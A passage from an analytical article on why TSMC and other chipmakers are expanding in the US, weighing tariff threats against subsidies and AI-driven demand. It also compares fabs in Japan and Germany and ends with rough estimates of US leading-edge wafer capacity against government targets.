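The boom therefore peaked about six months before Trump took office, and the first months of tariff threats brought no new surge. These figures can't fully test the effect of the tariffs, because they exclude machines, which make up most of a fab's cost, and because a pledge made in March 2025 takes a year or more to become a large construction site. They do show that tariffs did not cause the rise between 2021 and 2024.

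### Orders explain the pace

Subsidies were available to all of these companies, and all faced the same tariff threats, but their projects have moved at very different speeds, with the companies that had customers waiting moving fastest.

Intel won the largest CHIPS Act grant and would gain a lot from a tariff on its Taiwanese rival, yet in July 2025 it slowed its Ohio project again because it had too few orders. Samsung held back its Texas project until it signed a contract with Tesla. Micron brought forward its first Idaho fab in December 2025, when memory chips were in short supply. Texas Instruments says it will increase production in Sherman in line with demand.

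AI is the main source of demand for TSMC. Wei cited strong orders from AI customers when he announced in October 2025 that the company would bring 2-nanometre production to Arizona sooner, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Plans Faster Shift to N2 and More Advanced Nodes in Arizona* (2025). TSMC made its July 2026 pledge on the same day that it raised its worldwide investment budget for the year, which had been $52 billion to $56 billion. Wei expected demand to stay very strong until "probably 2029, 2030", according to *Taiwan's chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion* (Chan, 2026).

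Supporters of tariffs can reply that the threats helped produce these orders, since fear of a tariff gives chip buyers a reason to order from American fabs. That may be true of some buyers. Apple enlarged its American investment plans in August 2025, on the day Trump exempted companies like it from his promised 100% tariff. But by 2022 Apple had already committed to buying chips from TSMC in Arizona. Tesla's contract with Samsung is harder to judge, because neither company has explained how much tariffs mattered.

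### TSMC in Japan and Germany

TSMC has also built in two countries that threatened no chip tariff. Both paid a much larger share of the cost than the grant TSMC received for Arizona:

| | Arizona, first fab | Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | Dresden, Germany |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction began | 2021 | April 2022 | August 2024 |
| Volume production | Late 2024 | December 2024 | Planned for 2027 |
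| Process | 4 nm | 12 to 28 nm | 12 to 28 nm |
| Wafers a month | 24,000 | 55,000 | 40,000 |
| Direct government support | About 10% of the three-fab project, plus the tax credit | Up to ¥476 billion, over 40% of the cost | €5 billion, about half of the cost |

TSMC had both local customers and a subsidy for its fabs in Kumamoto, Japan, and Dresden, Germany. Sony and the car-parts maker Denso own part of the Kumamoto fab, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP each own 10% of the Dresden fab. These plants show that subsidies and customers can bring a TSMC fab to a new country without a tariff, at least for mature-node chips.

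TSMC first planned older processes for its second plant in Kumamoto, Japan, then switched it to 3 nanometres. The plant should start production in 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026), about a year after the 3-nanometre fab in Arizona. TSMC is also adding 3-nanometre fabs in Taiwan, and Wei said in October that the company had nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide. AI demand can explain why TSMC is expanding in Japan, Arizona and Taiwan at once, but a US chip tariff can't.

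Still, neither Japan nor Germany has attracted anything close to $265 billion. The main reason is probably that North American customers provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, whereas German carmakers need fewer and older chips. The tariff threat may also have contributed, but this comparison can't separate the two effects.

### The administration's account

The Trump administration credits its trade policy for the new investment. On the day of the July 2026 pledge, the Commerce Department attributed the money to that January's trade and investment deal with Taiwan, in a statement published by its standards agency, NIST (2026). Lutnick said Trump's leadership was "driving companies to invest in American manufacturing".

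TSMC announced its first extra $100 billion of investment in March 2025, five weeks after Trump threatened to tax Taiwanese chips, and received no new grant for it. The second came six months after a deal that gives companies larger duty-free quotas the more American capacity they plan. TSMC therefore had a reason to announce a large plan before Washington settled the details.

The administration also sped up the third fab through faster permitting, a less controversial method. TSMC had planned to break ground later in 2025, but after talks with the government it got its air permit and started on 29 April, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab; Commerce Secretary visits Phoenix site* (2025). Trump can also claim some credit for the original decision, since TSMC chose Arizona in May 2020, during his first term. At the December ceremony, Tim Cook,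 Apple's executive chairman, credited him with making American chip production a priority during that term, the Associated Press reported.

Wei gave investors a different reason for the July pledge. He thanked the federal, state and city governments for their support but said the new fabs were to meet "strong multi-year demand from our leading US Customers". Both sides have an interest in their own explanation, because TSMC would not want to tell shareholders that it was spending $100 billion under political pressure, and Lutnick would like the tariff policy to have worked.

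The tax credit's deadline at the end of 2026 may explain the timing of the latest groundbreakings better than either account. TSMC started early work on its fourth fab and first packaging plant in the spring, and broke ground on the fifth fab four weeks before the deadline. It gave no production date for the fifth fab, though it probably would have if it were racing to meet orders.

AI demand best explains how much TSMC is building, and subsidies explain much of when the American projects began. The most plausible effect of the tariff threats and the Taiwan deal was on where TSMC put its latest fabs. That effect is at most the $200 billion pledged since March 2025, and probably much smaller, since American customers wanted more capacity anyway. If AI demand fades before TSMC builds these fabs, that would test whether the tariff threat can hold the company to its pledge, because Wei's answer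 about the schedule leaves it free to delay them.

### Construction times, workers and suppliers

American fabs take longer to build than Asian ones. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* reports that TSMC's first Arizona fab took nearly five years from groundbreaking to production, against about two in Taiwan. The five-year figure seems to start from the 2020 announcement, because construction began in 2021 and production began in late 2024, about three and a half years later. TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took about two years and eight months. The second Arizona fab will have taken nearly five years, though TSMC left the finished building without machines for part of that time.

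The supply of workers is a second limit. In July 2023 TSMC delayed its first Arizona fab because it couldn't find enough skilled people to install its machines. The same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that 67,000 of the chip industry's new American jobs could go unfilled by 2030. To reach 18,000 employees in Arizona, TSMC has to hire about four times as many people as it has there today, while Intel and Amkor look for staff in the same city. More than 12,000 people already work on the construction site.

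The supplier network is growing but still thin. The City of Phoenix counts more than 70 chip-related expansions in Arizona since 2020, worth over $314 billion. If that total includes all of TSMC's $265 billion, everyone else accounts for about $49 billion, and Intel's fabs make up a large part of that.

Machines seem to be less of a constraint. Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, said in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks in the company's expansion because it works with toolmakers well in advance. Land isn't limiting the expansion either. TSMC has bought a second site in Phoenix, which gives it 2,000 acres, and in October Wei said he had sent a team to assess Texas.

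### How much capacity this adds up to

The best-known industry forecast, published by the Semiconductor Industry Association and BCG in May 2024, is now out of date. It projected that in 2032 the United States would have 14% of the world's chip capacity and 28% of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres. TSMC has since quadrupled its US investment pledge, which should raise the second figure, but Intel's delay in Ohio and TSMC's expansion in Taiwan and Japan lower it.

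More recent forecasts of the US share in 2030 differ, partly because they cover different chips. TrendForce's forecasts range from just over 20% to about 28% of advanced capacity, while Economy Minister Kung's is 15% of combined American and Taiwanese capacity below 5 nanometres.

The estimate below is a rough check based on the projects under way. TSMC said in 2022 that its first two Arizona fabs would make more than 600,000 wafers a year, so the second should add about 26,000 a month to the first one's 24,000. The estimate assumes that TSMC's later Arizona fabs are the same size as the second, that Intel runs Fab 52 at full capacity, that Samsung makes 20,000 wafers a month in Texas, and that construction goes smoothly.

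| New leading-edge fab | Wafers a month, end of 2028 | Wafers a month, end of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC, fab 1 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| TSMC, fab 2 | 26,000 | 26,000 |
| TSMC, fab 3 | 13,000 | 26,000 |
| TSMC, fab 4 | 0 | 26,000 |
| TSMC, fab 5 | 0 | 13,000 |
| Intel, Fab 52 | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| Samsung, Taylor | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 126,000 | 178,000 |

In June 2025 SEMI, the equipment makers' association, forecast that world capacity for 7-nanometre and newer chips would reach 1.4 million wafers a month in 2028. These fabs would then have 9% of it. By 2030 their output would have risen by 40%, but their share would be about 10% if world capacity kept growing by 13% a year. If TSMC made its third, fourth and fifth fabs twice as large, the share would be about 14%. Intel also has older fabs in Arizona and Oregon that meet or nearly meet the 7-nanometre cut-off, and including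 them would bring the total nearer to TrendForce's.

Lutnick's target of 40% of world leading-edge output by January 2029 would take 560,000 wafers a month, more than four times the estimate, even if every extra American wafer replaced one made abroad. Gina Raimondo's target of 20% by 2030 would take about 360,000 a month, twice the estimate, so whether it is met depends on how many of Intel's older fabs count toward it.

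Lutnick's other target, a share of the leading-edge chips Americans use, is much closer to being met. If Americans use a quarter of the world's leading-edge output and buy everything these fabs make, the fabs would supply 36% of American demand at the end of 2028 and about 40% at the end of 2030. If AI data centres have raised the American share of world use to half, those figures fall to 18% and 20%. Many of the wafers would still have to be packaged abroad, and AI processors would need memory from South Korea, at least until the new packaging plants and Micron's American fabs are running.

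There is no comparable way to reach Trump's forecast of a 40% to 60% American share of the world's chips of all kinds. The old industry forecast of 14% by 2032 was already based on American capacity tripling, and most of what TSMC has added since then is for leading-edge chips, which account for a small part of the world's wafers.
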